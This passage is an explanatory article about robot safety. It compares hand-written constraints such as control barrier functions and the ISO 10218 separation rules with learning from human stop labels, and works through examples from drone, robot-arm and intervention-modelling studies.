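# Learning Robot Safety from Human Stop Labels Instead of Written Constraints

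## What are a robot policy, a run and a safety constraint?

Engineers usually make a robot safe by writing rules for it, such as a minimum distance from people or a top speed, but some of what people mean by safe behaviour is hard to write as rules. Software can instead learn it from human judgement. A person watches the robot at work, often in simulation, and stops any attempt that begins to look unsafe. The software then infers from the stopped attempts which situations the robot should avoid. This approach draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and on statistics, which can put an upper limit on how often the system fails to give a warning.

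Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) describe one such session at Stanford University in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, had to steer by camera through a gate. The researchers simulated 200 flights inside a photorealistic copy of a real room, and one researcher watched the replays. Judging by eye, the researcher ended a flight whenever the drone seemed to have strayed too far to make it through the gate. This happened in 45 flights, and the other 155 ran to their end.

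A robot's policy is the rule, hand-built or learned, by which it chooses its next action from what it senses. The policy that flew the drone was a neural network. Its inputs were a camera image and a short history of the drone's measurements and commands. Each action it output consisted of four numbers, one for the total thrust of the rotors and three for how fast the drone should rotate about each axis. A policy may also involve chance. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so the same situation can lead to different actions.

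A state is the list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For another of their drones, Feldman and colleagues used nine numbers: three for position, three for tilt and heading, and three for velocity. The list has to include velocity because a drone flying at a ladder from half a metre away is in more danger than one hovering at the same spot. The list doesn't include the ladder. This works as long as the ladder stays put, because the drone's position then determines its distance from the ladder, but these nine numbers would not be enough in a room where people move the furniture.

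A run, also called a rollout or a trajectory, is one execution of a policy from start to end. The researchers draw the start conditions at random. In the gate flights, they varied the starting state and physical properties such as the drone's mass. From the starting state, the policy picks an action, the physics (or the simulator) produces the next state, and the two steps repeat until the robot reaches its goal, becomes unsafe or runs out of time. If every flight the person watches begins in front of the gate, the stops provide little information about flights that begin beside it, so Feldman and colleagues advise drawing start states that match those the robot will meet in use.

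### Constraints that someone writes in advance

The usual alternative to a person with a stop button is a written constraint, a safety rule stated in advance as a formula or limit on states or actions. The simplest kind requires a distance to stay positive. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small car on a race track that fits in a space of six metres by four. The car's state has five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The car must stay between the track's edges, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and turn no faster than 60 degrees per second. A single function h(s) of the state s can express all these limits by being zero or positive while the car obeys them all and negative once it breaks any. The constraint is that h(s) ≥ 0 at every moment of the run. Engineers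 commonly choose h so that its size is also the distance to the nearest violation.

Designers who train robots by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a numerical reward, more often write a budget. Each action in each state carries a cost, and the expected total over a run must stay under a threshold B:

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ B

Here c is the cost, a₀ and a₁ are the actions, and E is the average over many runs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must not exceed the charge in its battery before it reaches a charging station. This kind of constraint is appealing partly because it is mathematically convenient. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the total cost has the same structure as the total reward, so a training algorithm can combine the two into one weighted score.

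A limit on average cost can still allow unsafe runs. Suppose that each time step in which a robot arm touches a vase has a cost of 1, and that the budget is an average of 0.1 per run. An arm that touches the vase for two steps in each of five runs out of 100, and never in the other 95, has an average cost of exactly 0.1, so it stays within budget despite hitting the vase in five runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. The budget does limit how many runs involve contact. The probability that a run ever touches the vase is at most the expected number of steps spent touching it, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the different kinds of constraint, so a budget of 0.1 caps the share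 of runs with any contact at 10%. If that is not safe enough, a designer can require the cost to stay under a limit at every step with probability one, which is much closer to the race car's rule.

Budgets are still used for current robots. *SafeVLA* applies one to vision-language-action policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that training against an expected total often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It separates states where the robot can safely pursue its task from states where it should first recover.

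A constraint can also be built into a planner. In model predictive control, the robot uses a mathematical model of its own motion to search, at every step, for the best sequence of actions over a short stretch of the future. Feldman and colleagues used such a planner for their nine-number drone, with a horizon of 20 steps. It looks for 20 actions that bring the drone close to its goal without departing much from a reference action, and it considers only plans in which every predicted state and action stays within the stated limits, such as a minimum height above the floor. The drone carries out the first action, discards the other 19, measures its new state and plans again, which lets it correct for gusts and errors in the model.

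Such a system contains no formula for the safe states, so Wang and colleagues class it as an implicit certificate of safety. A state counts as safe if the planner can find a plan from there that meets all the limits. This is convenient but leaves two gaps. First, the planner enforces only the limits it is given. When Feldman and colleagues put four obstacles in the drone's way and left them out of the planner's constraints, the drone crashed in 52% of the runs. Second, the planning horizon can be too short. If a vehicle needs 30 steps to stop and its planner plans only 20 steps ahead, a plan can satisfy every limit and still take the vehicle to a state from which no acceptable plan exists.

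### Failure, and the point where failure becomes inevitable

That last case requires us to distinguish having failed from being bound to fail. A car heading for a tree at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), with two metres to go, has not crashed, but the driver has no action left that avoids the tree. The UK Highway Code allows 14 metres for braking alone at that speed, and Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, which reproduces the Code's figures, criticises them as too short. Swerving does not help either, because the car covers two metres in about 0.15 seconds. In that time, even a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, roughly the most that ordinary tyres can give, would move it about 11 centimetres.

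Control theorists keep the two situations apart by name. The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, here the car against the tree. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which failure can no longer be avoided, whatever the robot does. It includes the failure set, since nobody can avoid a crash that has already occurred. In notation close to that of Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*:

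F = { s : h(s) < 0 } and BRT(F) = { s : V(s) < 0 }

F is the failure set, and BRT(F) is its backward reachable tube. The function h is the signed distance defined earlier. V(s) is the smallest value h will take if the robot starts in state s and acts as well as it can. For the car, h is two metres, but V is already negative.

The idea is old in robotics and has had several names. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a large wall at 100 km/h. LaValle also shows that the region grows quickly with speed, because with a fixed braking force the stopping distance rises with the square of the speed. The Highway Code's braking distances follow this pattern, with 6 metres at 20 miles per hour and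 24 metres at 40, so the region in front of a tree where an approaching car can no longer avoid a collision is four times as deep at the higher speed. On the race track of Wang and colleagues, the boundary of the safe states moves inward from the track's edge as the car speeds up, for the same reason.

The tube therefore depends on the machine as well as on the obstacle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses a car driving through a forest as its example and finds a larger tube for a sluggish vehicle than for a nimble one. For a vehicle that could stop or turn on the spot, the tube would shrink to the failure set. The paper's definition also allows for disturbances such as wind or friction, so a state counts as safe only if some way of steering avoids failure under the worst disturbance included in the model.

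A warning that first comes when the car is already inside the tube is too late to prevent the crash. The tube is hard to obtain from a written constraint. Tabbara and colleagues note that the traditional methods need a formally defined failure set and a model of how the system moves, and that they do not scale beyond a few dimensions. So even an engineer who can say exactly where the trees are still has to work out when the car should brake.

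### Missed failures and false alarms

A warning system's miss rate is the share of unsafe runs in which it gives no warning, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe runs in which it gives one. Suppose a system watches 200 flights with the same split as the gate flights, where the labeller (the person who gives the safety labels) would stop 45 and let 155 finish. The warning counts below are invented for illustration.

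| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller would stop the flight | 41 | 4 | 45 |
| Labeller would let it finish | 31 | 124 | 155 |

The miss rate is 4 out of 45, or about 9%. The false alarm rate is 31 out of 155, or 20%. Which error is worse depends on what happens after a warning. If the drone just stops and hovers, a false alarm wastes some time, while a miss may mean losing the drone. If a person has to take over the controls at every warning, 31 needless interruptions in 200 flights may be too many to tolerate.

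Lowering the miss rate generally raises the false alarm rate, and vice versa, because a single threshold controls both. A system built on stop labels compares the drone's present state with the states in which the labeller stopped earlier flights, and it warns when the similarity passes the threshold. Requiring less similarity catches more unsafe flights but also flags more safe flights that pass near those states. In the example, it might cut the misses from 4 to 1 and double the false alarms to 62. A system that always warns has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so a miss rate alone shows very little about how well a system works. Feldman and colleagues let the user choose a maximum miss rate and set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to ensure that a chosen share of new ones falls within the threshold. The user does not choose the false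 alarm rate, but a better measure of similarity between states can lower it without raising the miss rate.

The chance that a particular warning is right depends on how common unsafe runs are, as well as on the two rates. In the table, 41 of the 72 warnings are justified, a little over half. Suppose the same system, with both rates unchanged, monitored a better drone that got into trouble in only 1 flight out of 100. In 10,000 flights it would issue about 91 justified warnings and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than one warning in twenty would be correct. False alarms therefore become a bigger concern for the operator as the policy gets safer.

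Whether a person's stops can replace a constraint that nobody managed to write depends on how many runs the person must watch before the warnings are useful, and on whether the warnings are still reliable in conditions the person never saw.

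## Why is robot safety hard to write down?

Feldman and colleagues give three reasons why a safety constraint may be hard to write. The robot's environment can be uncertain, its policy can be too complex to inspect, and people can differ in what they consider safe. Better engineering can reduce the uncertainty and complexity, but it does not resolve disagreement about what is safe.

### Soft tissue, dropped objects and fast drones

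Their example of an uncertain environment is surgery, where a robot must handle soft tissue without doing needless damage. An engineer might start by limiting how many newtons of force the instrument can apply. But the force tissue can bear depends on the organ, the patient and how far the tissue has already stretched, and the tissue changes shape as the robot pushes on it. A limit strict enough for the most delicate case could make the operation impossible, and a looser one could allow a tear. Spilled drinks and toppling stacks are hard to capture in formulas for similar reasons.

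Safe driving is also hard to describe because it depends so much on what other people do. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers a self-driving car that learns from a reward for progress and a cost for unsafe behaviour. The reward is easy to write because it can be based on the time taken to reach the destination. The cost has to cover every dangerous manoeuvre, including aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, and account for all nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Even if someone wrote such a function, evaluating it throughout a detailed simulation could require too much computation.

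The example of a complex policy is a robot arm that works from camera images and sometimes drops things. The failure is easy to define, because the object ends up on the floor, but it is hard to say in advance which images will lead the neural network to a bad grip. Even an exact backward reachable tube would not be enough to predict this, because it contains only the states from which no action can prevent the drop. This policy may also drop objects that a better policy would have held.

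More modelling effort could help in both cases. Engineers can measure how tissue deforms, add force sensors, or run the arm thousands of times and record which images came before a drop. This may be slow and expensive, but whether the tissue tears or the object falls is a matter of fact, so an experiment can show that a proposed formula is wrong.

The third example is the speed at which a drone may fly near a person. Suppose one person is comfortable with a drone passing a metre away at two metres per second, and another wants it to slow to half a metre per second. An engineer could know the drone's braking distance, its sensor errors and the injury it would cause at each speed, and still not know which speed limit to write. The engineer can calculate the speed above which the drone could not stop in time for anybody, but below that, the acceptable speed depends on the people. The engineer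 can ask them, but the data are then human judgements, and someone still has to decide whether to follow the average person or the most cautious one. The difficulty here has little to do with mathematics, because the constraint is trivial to write once someone has made that choice.

### A drone flies through a ladder

The three difficulties can occur together. In one drone experiment, Feldman and colleagues started with a planner that already had written constraints for avoiding obstacles. The software took a three-dimensional reconstruction of the room, covered the nearby surfaces with balls, and required the planned path to stay outside them. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and rejected 52. In some of the rejected flights, the drone flew too low over a table or tried to go under it, and in others it went through a ladder instead of around it.

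A small enough drone can fly between the legs of a stepladder without touching anything. If the constraint is that the distance from the drone's body to the nearest surface must stay positive, this flight satisfies it. The labeller still rejects the flight, and it is hard to say what the rule should have been.

Requiring more clearance does not fix the rule. Suppose the drone is 30 centimetres across and the gap between the ladder's legs is 60 centimetres, so a perfectly centred flight leaves 15 centimetres on each side. A 20-centimetre minimum forbids that flight, but it also forbids flying through every other gap narrower than 70 centimetres, including a 65-centimetre gate that the drone is supposed to fly through. It still allows the drone to fly through a larger ladder with 80 centimetres between its legs. The rule also needs an exception for landing, because the drone has to come within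 20 centimetres of the floor.

Another repair is to treat each object as solid, as if someone had stretched a sheet tightly around it. The spaces between the ladder's legs and under the table then count as parts of those objects, which matches the labeller's objections. Unfortunately, the opening of a gate also counts as part of the gate. The rule also still allows the drone to fly through the gap behind a plank leaning against a wall, because that gap belongs to neither the plank nor the wall.

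A rule could instead name the objects, saying that the drone must not fly through ladders but may fly through gates. This requires software that recognises ladders reliably, and someone has to complete the list of forbidden objects. A painter's trestle and a clothes horse probably belong on it. Scaffolding is less clear, since the drone may have been sent to inspect it, and some scaffolds have gaps between the posts wide enough to walk through.

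Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026) take this route for a walking robot in *Safe-SAGE*. They call purely geometric methods "semantically blind" because these methods make a robot avoid a person and a chair of the same size in the same way. They note that a hospital robot may graze a wall but should keep well away from a patient. Their system uses a camera to recognise people, tracks them with other sensors when they leave the camera's view, and gives them a wider margin than static objects. It can also make the robot favour one side when passing someone. The researchers tuned the margin for each class of object by hand, and leave a more principled or learned choice to future work.

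The right fix also depends on why the labeller objected. If the worry was that a gust could push the drone into a leg of the ladder, a wider margin would be enough, and the flight might be acceptable in still air. If the worry was that people climb ladders, the drone should avoid the whole ladder and the space above it, not just the legs.

A formula might still be able to match the labeller, since an engineer can keep adding exceptions and may eventually get the two to agree in every case anyone has tried. But the only way to check each exception is to compare the formula's result with the labeller's judgement, so that judgement is already the standard and the formula is an attempt to copy it. This is a good reason to collect the judgements directly, at least for hazards like this one.

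### Where written constraints are stronger

Keeping a robot arm from hitting a factory worker is a different kind of problem, because nearly everyone agrees on what should not happen and the relevant quantities are easy to measure. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, study a rule called speed and separation monitoring, under which the arm must move more slowly the closer a person comes. They give the classical version as a maximum speed. Rearranged as the distance d that the arm needs, it is:

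d = C + v_h (T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a)

C is the gap that must remain once the arm has stopped, v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, T is the robot's reaction time, v is the arm's speed towards the person, and a is its deceleration when braking. The term with v_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, and the last two terms are the distance the arm covers in that time. Parma and colleagues set C to 0.25 metres, v_h to 1.6 metres per second, T to 0.15 seconds and a to 2.5 metres per second squared. With these values, an arm moving at one metre per second must be at least 1.48 metres from the person, and at a quarter of that speed it needs 0.70 metres. When the person is within 0.49 metres, the arm has to stand still.

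This rule covers every distance and speed, including combinations that nobody has tested. It also works without a prior accident or near miss, whereas the method of Feldman and colleagues assumes that the labeller has stopped at least one run. An inspector can check the rule because the reaction time and the braking rate are measurable. Anyone who reads the formula can also see its weak point, which is that a person running at the robot moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.

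Parma and colleagues also propose a stronger version, which uses a control barrier function. Like the race car's h, it must never fall below zero. Here h is the smallest distance predicted between the person and the arm during an emergency stop, minus C, and the prediction takes account of whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. At every moment the controller may choose only motions for which

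dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative. The proof holds for every safe starting state, provided that the model is accurate and that a permitted motion exists. If the software finds none, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

The classical rule slows work considerably in practice. In a 15,000-second simulation, a controller that followed it kept halting and completed only 41 laps of a pick-and-place path, or about one every six minutes. A safety filter using the new function completed 994, but it let the arm swerve far from the planned path, which in a factory could mean hitting a fixture or confusing the worker. Parma and colleagues therefore limited how far each joint could stray and added a way to slow the task down, which together reduced the average deviation by 63% compared with the filter.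 Here too, an engineer had to repair a rule that permitted something undesirable. The repair was easier than for the ladder because nobody disputes that an arm should stay close to its planned path.

### What the robot safety standard specifies

Written rules can also become public standards. ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the complete installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the current edition with the 2011 edition and reports several numerical thresholds.

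The standard now sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving parts, exerts at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of five kilograms) and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot is in Class II. These figures determine which requirements apply and are not a general speed limit for robots near people. The safety functions of a Class II robot, such as the circuit that monitors its speed, must reach performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Those of a Class I robot need only reach level b, which means fewer than one per 100,000 hours.

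The figure of 250 millimetres per second also appears in Part 2, as the cap for a safety function called reduced speed. Even a rule with an exact number can leave a careful reader unsure when it applies. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a post on the forum of the robot maker Universal Robots, a robot user who had already taken the standard's guidance on contact force and pressure into account quotes the clause and asks whether the robot must obey the speed cap as well.

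The guidance on force and pressure is based on pain. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition takes over most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and that it lists pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of where such limits come from, contrasts the specification's worst-case figures with newer experiments, which measure when pain begins and how much of it people can tolerate in different parts of the body. Where the body is softer or tolerates more force, a robot could safely move faster. Pain is subjective, but a committee set numerical limits for it by relying on measurements and choosing cautiously. This suggests that a written limit can deal with a subjective question if people accept one answer for everybody, though it does not help someone who wants the robot to keep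 further away than the standard requires.

The standard also leaves much to human judgement. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that safety depends on the whole application, not just the robot. The same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. The company that installs the robot must carry out a risk assessment, and Hartmann and colleagues count 22 kinds of task for it to consider, up from 10 in the old edition.

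Many robots fall outside the standard. ISO excludes medical and airborne uses from Part 2, along with consumer products and service robots that the public can access. Part 2 therefore covers neither the surgical robot nor the drone in Feldman and colleagues' examples.

### Hard limits around learned behaviour

Engineers can combine learning with written limits. Several systems from 2026 let a robot learn its task but keep some hard limits on its actions. The systems differ in when those limits take effect.

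*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) applies the limits during training. It trains a four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon, where nobody can rescue it after a fall. Breaking a limit in training can end the attempt early, so the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. In simulation, the finished policy broke none of the hard limits. It also spent up to ten times less time beyond the soft limits than a policy trained without any, and under normal conditions it placed the end of its arm within 3.22 centimetres of the target on average. But the limits only shape what the policy learns and do not block a bad action later, so its record on simulated terrain does not guarantee that it will stay within them on the Moon.

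*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) lets AI coding agents improve manipulation policies on real robots with little human supervision. The agents first build the test environment with human feedback, including limits on where the robot may reach and how it may move. If the robot breaks a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the system resets the scene. The agents can't change the environment once it is finished, so they can't raise the success rate by loosening the limits. The resulting policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, where one attempt could include up to eight tries. This shows that robots can learn precise work inside fixed limits, but the task success rate is weak evidence of how well those limits prevent damage, especially since the reset comes only after the robot has crossed one.

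In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) correct a robot's actions before it carries them out. They start with π0.5, a vision-language-action policy that plans 20 arm positions at a time by gradually refining a rough first guess. Their safeguard needs only a program that tests whether a given position is allowed, not a formula for the safe positions. In their experiment, the program checks for collisions and joints beyond their range.

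The guess starts from an allowed position. Each time the policy proposes a change to it, the safeguard checks points along the line from the old position to the new one. If it finds a forbidden point, it locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the last allowed point and the first forbidden one, then cuts the change short just before the boundary. During training, the safeguard also tests pairs of points on either side of the boundary to estimate which way it faces. The policy can use this estimate to learn to steer along an obstacle instead of repeatedly triggering the safeguard.

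Ma and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot arm that had to move one bottle past another. They ran each version 30 times.

| Version of π0.5 | Tasks completed | Steps within the limits | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
| Safeguard, without boundary estimate in training | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| Full safeguard | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.345 s |

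The safeguard removed every violation, and the drop from 13 completed tasks to 11 is too small to mean much with 30 attempts. Planning took about 19 times as long, but a bigger obstacle to using the method on a real robot is that the checking program used exact positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors, and whether the safeguard still removed every violation would depend on how accurate the estimates were.

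The checking program gives a yes or no answer, as a person with a stop button does, but a computer can run it many more times for a single plan than a person could manage. However, a collision check would approve a flight through the ladder that didn't hit anything.

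## What does a person tell a robot by stopping it?

When a person stops the drone on its way through the ladder, the stop label records both that the run was unsafe and the step at which the person stopped it. A labeller can stop a 200-step run at any step or let it finish. With these 201 possible answers, the label carries at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7, bits of information. A safe-or-unsafe label for the whole run carries at most one bit.

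A stop is usually also a forecast of failure. The labeller of the gate flights, for example, did not wait for a crash. This makes the label useful, because it marks a moment when someone might still have been able to act, but it also means the label can be wrong. Once the run has ended, nobody knows whether the drone would have recovered, although an engineer could find out in a simulator by letting the flight continue.

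The label doesn't give the reason for the stop, so the software can't distinguish a stop prompted by a gust of wind from one prompted by a person on the ladder. It also leaves out the severity, so a drone about to brush a curtain gets the same label as one about to hit a child. The label doesn't specify a better action either.

The missing action matters most when a robot learns its whole task from stops. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander. A simple rule served as the supervisor and stopped the craft whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. The lander learned to land when training started from a policy that already contained some information about the task and penalised departures from it. The paper also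 proves that if several ways of behaving avoid all stops, any fixed method of choosing among them will choose badly for some task. The problem is smaller for Feldman and colleagues, who use stops to learn what the drone should avoid and leave its goal to the original policy or planner.

### Blocked moves and emergency stops

Researchers were training systems on human interventions well before the Stanford work. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a program learn to play Atari games, which were slowed down so the person could keep up. For 4.5 hours, the person checked every frame, blocked any move that would cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate these decisions, and it took over the supervision at full speed.

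The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong the paddle must not approach the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders the player must not shoot its own barriers. The network prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the player must not die on the first level, it cut deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001 but could not eliminate them, partly because the learning program found situations where the network made mistakes. The researchers also estimated that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

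*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) brought the idea closer to inferring a constraint. It proposes that a supervisor has an internal "safe set" of states and steps in when a robot seems about to leave it, so software can try to reconstruct the set from the interventions. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, studied emergency stops during training, made either by an expert or by an automatic trigger. Their automatic trigger needs only recordings of the states an expert visits. It ends a run when the robot enters a state that the expert rarely or never visited, and it may rule out only a limited amount of the expert's own behaviour.

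### A formula for when people stop

To infer danger from a stop, software needs some assumption about how danger leads a person to stop. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, propose this one:

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp( −α E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] )

Here s is the present state, which is also s₀, and π is the robot's policy. The function c gives the danger of taking an action in a state, and E is the average over the ways the run might continue. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes danger count for less the further ahead it is. The positive number α scales the whole sum. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same work, calls α the supervisor's "worriedness". Both α and γ describe the labeller's caution. A larger α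 makes a stop more likely whenever there is any danger ahead, and a larger γ gives distant danger more weight.

Suppose a collision with a cost of 1 lies ten steps ahead, nothing else is dangerous, and α is 1. The sum is then γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.8 it equals 0.107, so the chance of a stop is 1 − exp(−0.107), or about 10%. With γ = 0.97 the sum is 0.737 and the chance is about 52%. The same calculation for other distances gives:

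| Steps until the collision | Chance of a stop, γ = 0.8 | Chance of a stop, γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 0% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 52% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 0 | 63% | 63% |

These chances are for a single step, and they accumulate because the labeller chooses again at every step. If the run begins long before the collision, a labeller with γ = 0.8 has a 50% chance of stopping it by about nine steps before impact. With γ = 0.97, the chance reaches 50% about 127 steps before impact. A modest-looking change in γ can therefore move the typical stop a long way.

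The software has to use the formula in reverse, to infer c from the stops. Poletti and colleagues do this with Bayesian inference. The program tries many candidate descriptions of where the danger lies and gives more weight to those under which both the actual stops and the uninterrupted runs were likely.

They tested this in a simulated arena with one goal and five fixed hazards. The agent first learned to reach the goal without regard to the hazards. A teacher then gave it ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds. Afterwards it collected about five times as much reward as the best of three agents that had received no feedback, even though two of those had trained for far longer. This is probably because touching a hazard reset the arena, so the agents without feedback kept losing their progress.

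The teacher in this experiment was a program that followed the formula, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the learner's assumption about the kind of teacher was correct. Nobody can guarantee that with a human teacher. If a far-sighted teacher stops runs 100 steps before a hazard but the software assumes a short-sighted teacher, it will place the danger near the stop instead of at the hazard.

To check the formula against people, the researchers surveyed 100 volunteers online. Each watched nine videos, all showing 5,000-step runs in which the agent hit at most one hazard, and indicated whether they would stop the agent and, if so, at which step. The researchers plotted results for four of the videos, keeping α at 1 and trying several values of γ between 0.7 and 0.98. At least one value gave a stop close to the median human stop in three of these videos, but none did in the second video. The test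 is lenient because only one of several predictions had to match. The results support the idea that people look ahead and discount distant danger, but they don't establish how far ahead a given labeller looks.

### The labeller's beliefs about the robot

The policy π appears in the formula because the same state can be safe under one policy and dangerous under another. A drone heading for a wall at two metres per second is safe if its policy always turns in time. But the labeller can't inspect the policy, so Poletti and colleagues note that the relevant π is the one the labeller believes the robot has.

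Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build a model of intervention around this belief. They ask the reader to imagine a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. A person intervenes because they predict that the arm will hit the jar, and would be less likely to do so if the jar were plastic. In their model, the chance of an intervention rises with

(value of the person's own action) − (value expected from the robot's action) − c

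where c is now the effort of intervening. They tested the model with ten people who supervised an arm fitting a block into a box and could take over its controls. It predicted their interventions better than a neural network without this structure, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. Effort matters for stop labels too. Ending a simulated flight costs the labeller almost nothing, so labels from replays may be stricter than the decisions of an operator who has to halt a real production line.

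*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, shows how strongly beliefs about a robot can change the feedback it gets. Its 60 participants each watched an arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they chose. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

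People corrected the competent robot more readily than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let some of its failures pass. They failed to correct 3% of the competent robot's failures, against 11% of the incompetent one's. They also needlessly corrected 10% of the competent robot's successful attempts, against 2% for the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. Participants pushed the robot's arm rather than pressing a stop button, and each combination of robot skill and movement style had only ten participants. Even so, the result is a reason to collect new labels after improving a policy. The new policy may handle states in which the old one needed stopping, and the labeller may also have become stricter.

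### Stopping too early or too late

People also corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one when the arm moved efficiently or made its target obvious. They corrected the competent robot with about 14 to 16% of its path left, and the incompetent robot with only 4 to 5% left. A delay like this can determine whether a stop label is useful for prevention.

Suppose a labeller needs half a second to react and the drone flies at two metres per second. The error state, the last state before the stop, is a metre beyond where the labeller first saw the danger. If the drone can no longer brake in time from there, the error state is already in the backward reachable tube, and a warning triggered only by similar states will come too late. A labeller watching a recorded run can rewind and mark an earlier moment, which is harder with a moving robot. Delay also makes it harder to tell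 which action caused the problem. When Pronovost and colleagues made their simulated supervisor stop each run a fixed number of steps late, the method that learned only from avoiding stops performed worse, while the one that stayed close to an existing policy still performed well.

How early a person must step in depends on the hazard. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand prevents it, and they used only such catastrophes in their experiments. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move away from the forbidden zone at the last moment. But the mistake that loses a point may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A labeller who waits until the loss is obvious marks a state where it is too late to prevent it, and spotting the earlier mistake takes skill at the game.

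A drone can stop by hovering in place, but a humanoid robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, so it needs a controlled way to stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) therefore trains a policy to bring the robot to rest and a separate estimator of whether it can still stop safely. A labeller watching such a robot has to judge both the danger ahead and how long the robot needs to stop.

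A stop that comes too early marks a state from which the robot would have recovered, so the warning system will raise false alarms near that state. Where a missed warning would do more harm than a false alarm, a labeller should tend to stop early. But a labeller who stops at every wobble may produce a system that hardly lets the robot move.

### Verdicts on whole runs

A person could instead watch a run to the end and give one verdict. This saves deciding on an exact moment, but the software then has to work out which states were to blame. Chirra and colleagues, whose example of the self-driving car came up earlier, let the evaluator judge either a whole run or shorter segments of it. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. Their method, called RLSF, then gives every state in the segment the segment's label and trains a classifier on the result. With enough data,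 its estimate that a state is safe approaches

(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments)

and it treats the state as unsafe if this falls below one half.

Giving a whole segment one verdict can make harmless states count as unsafe. In the drone experiment with the planner, the labeller rejected 52 of 100 flights. If every flight had passed once through the same harmless spot near the start, and the only feedback had been one verdict per flight, the spot would have scored 48 out of 100 and counted as unsafe. A stop label avoids this by marking where the trouble began. Chirra and colleagues prove that, given enough feedback, the method can overestimate danger but not underestimate it. Shorter segments reduce the error but require more questions. In tasks with small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly, the researchers had to ask about single states.

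Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, also start from one verdict per run but divide the blame differently. Their model estimates, after each step, the probability that the run so far is safe. This probability can stay level or fall but never rise, because a later action can't undo an earlier violation. It is therefore a product of one factor per step:

P(run is safe) = p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

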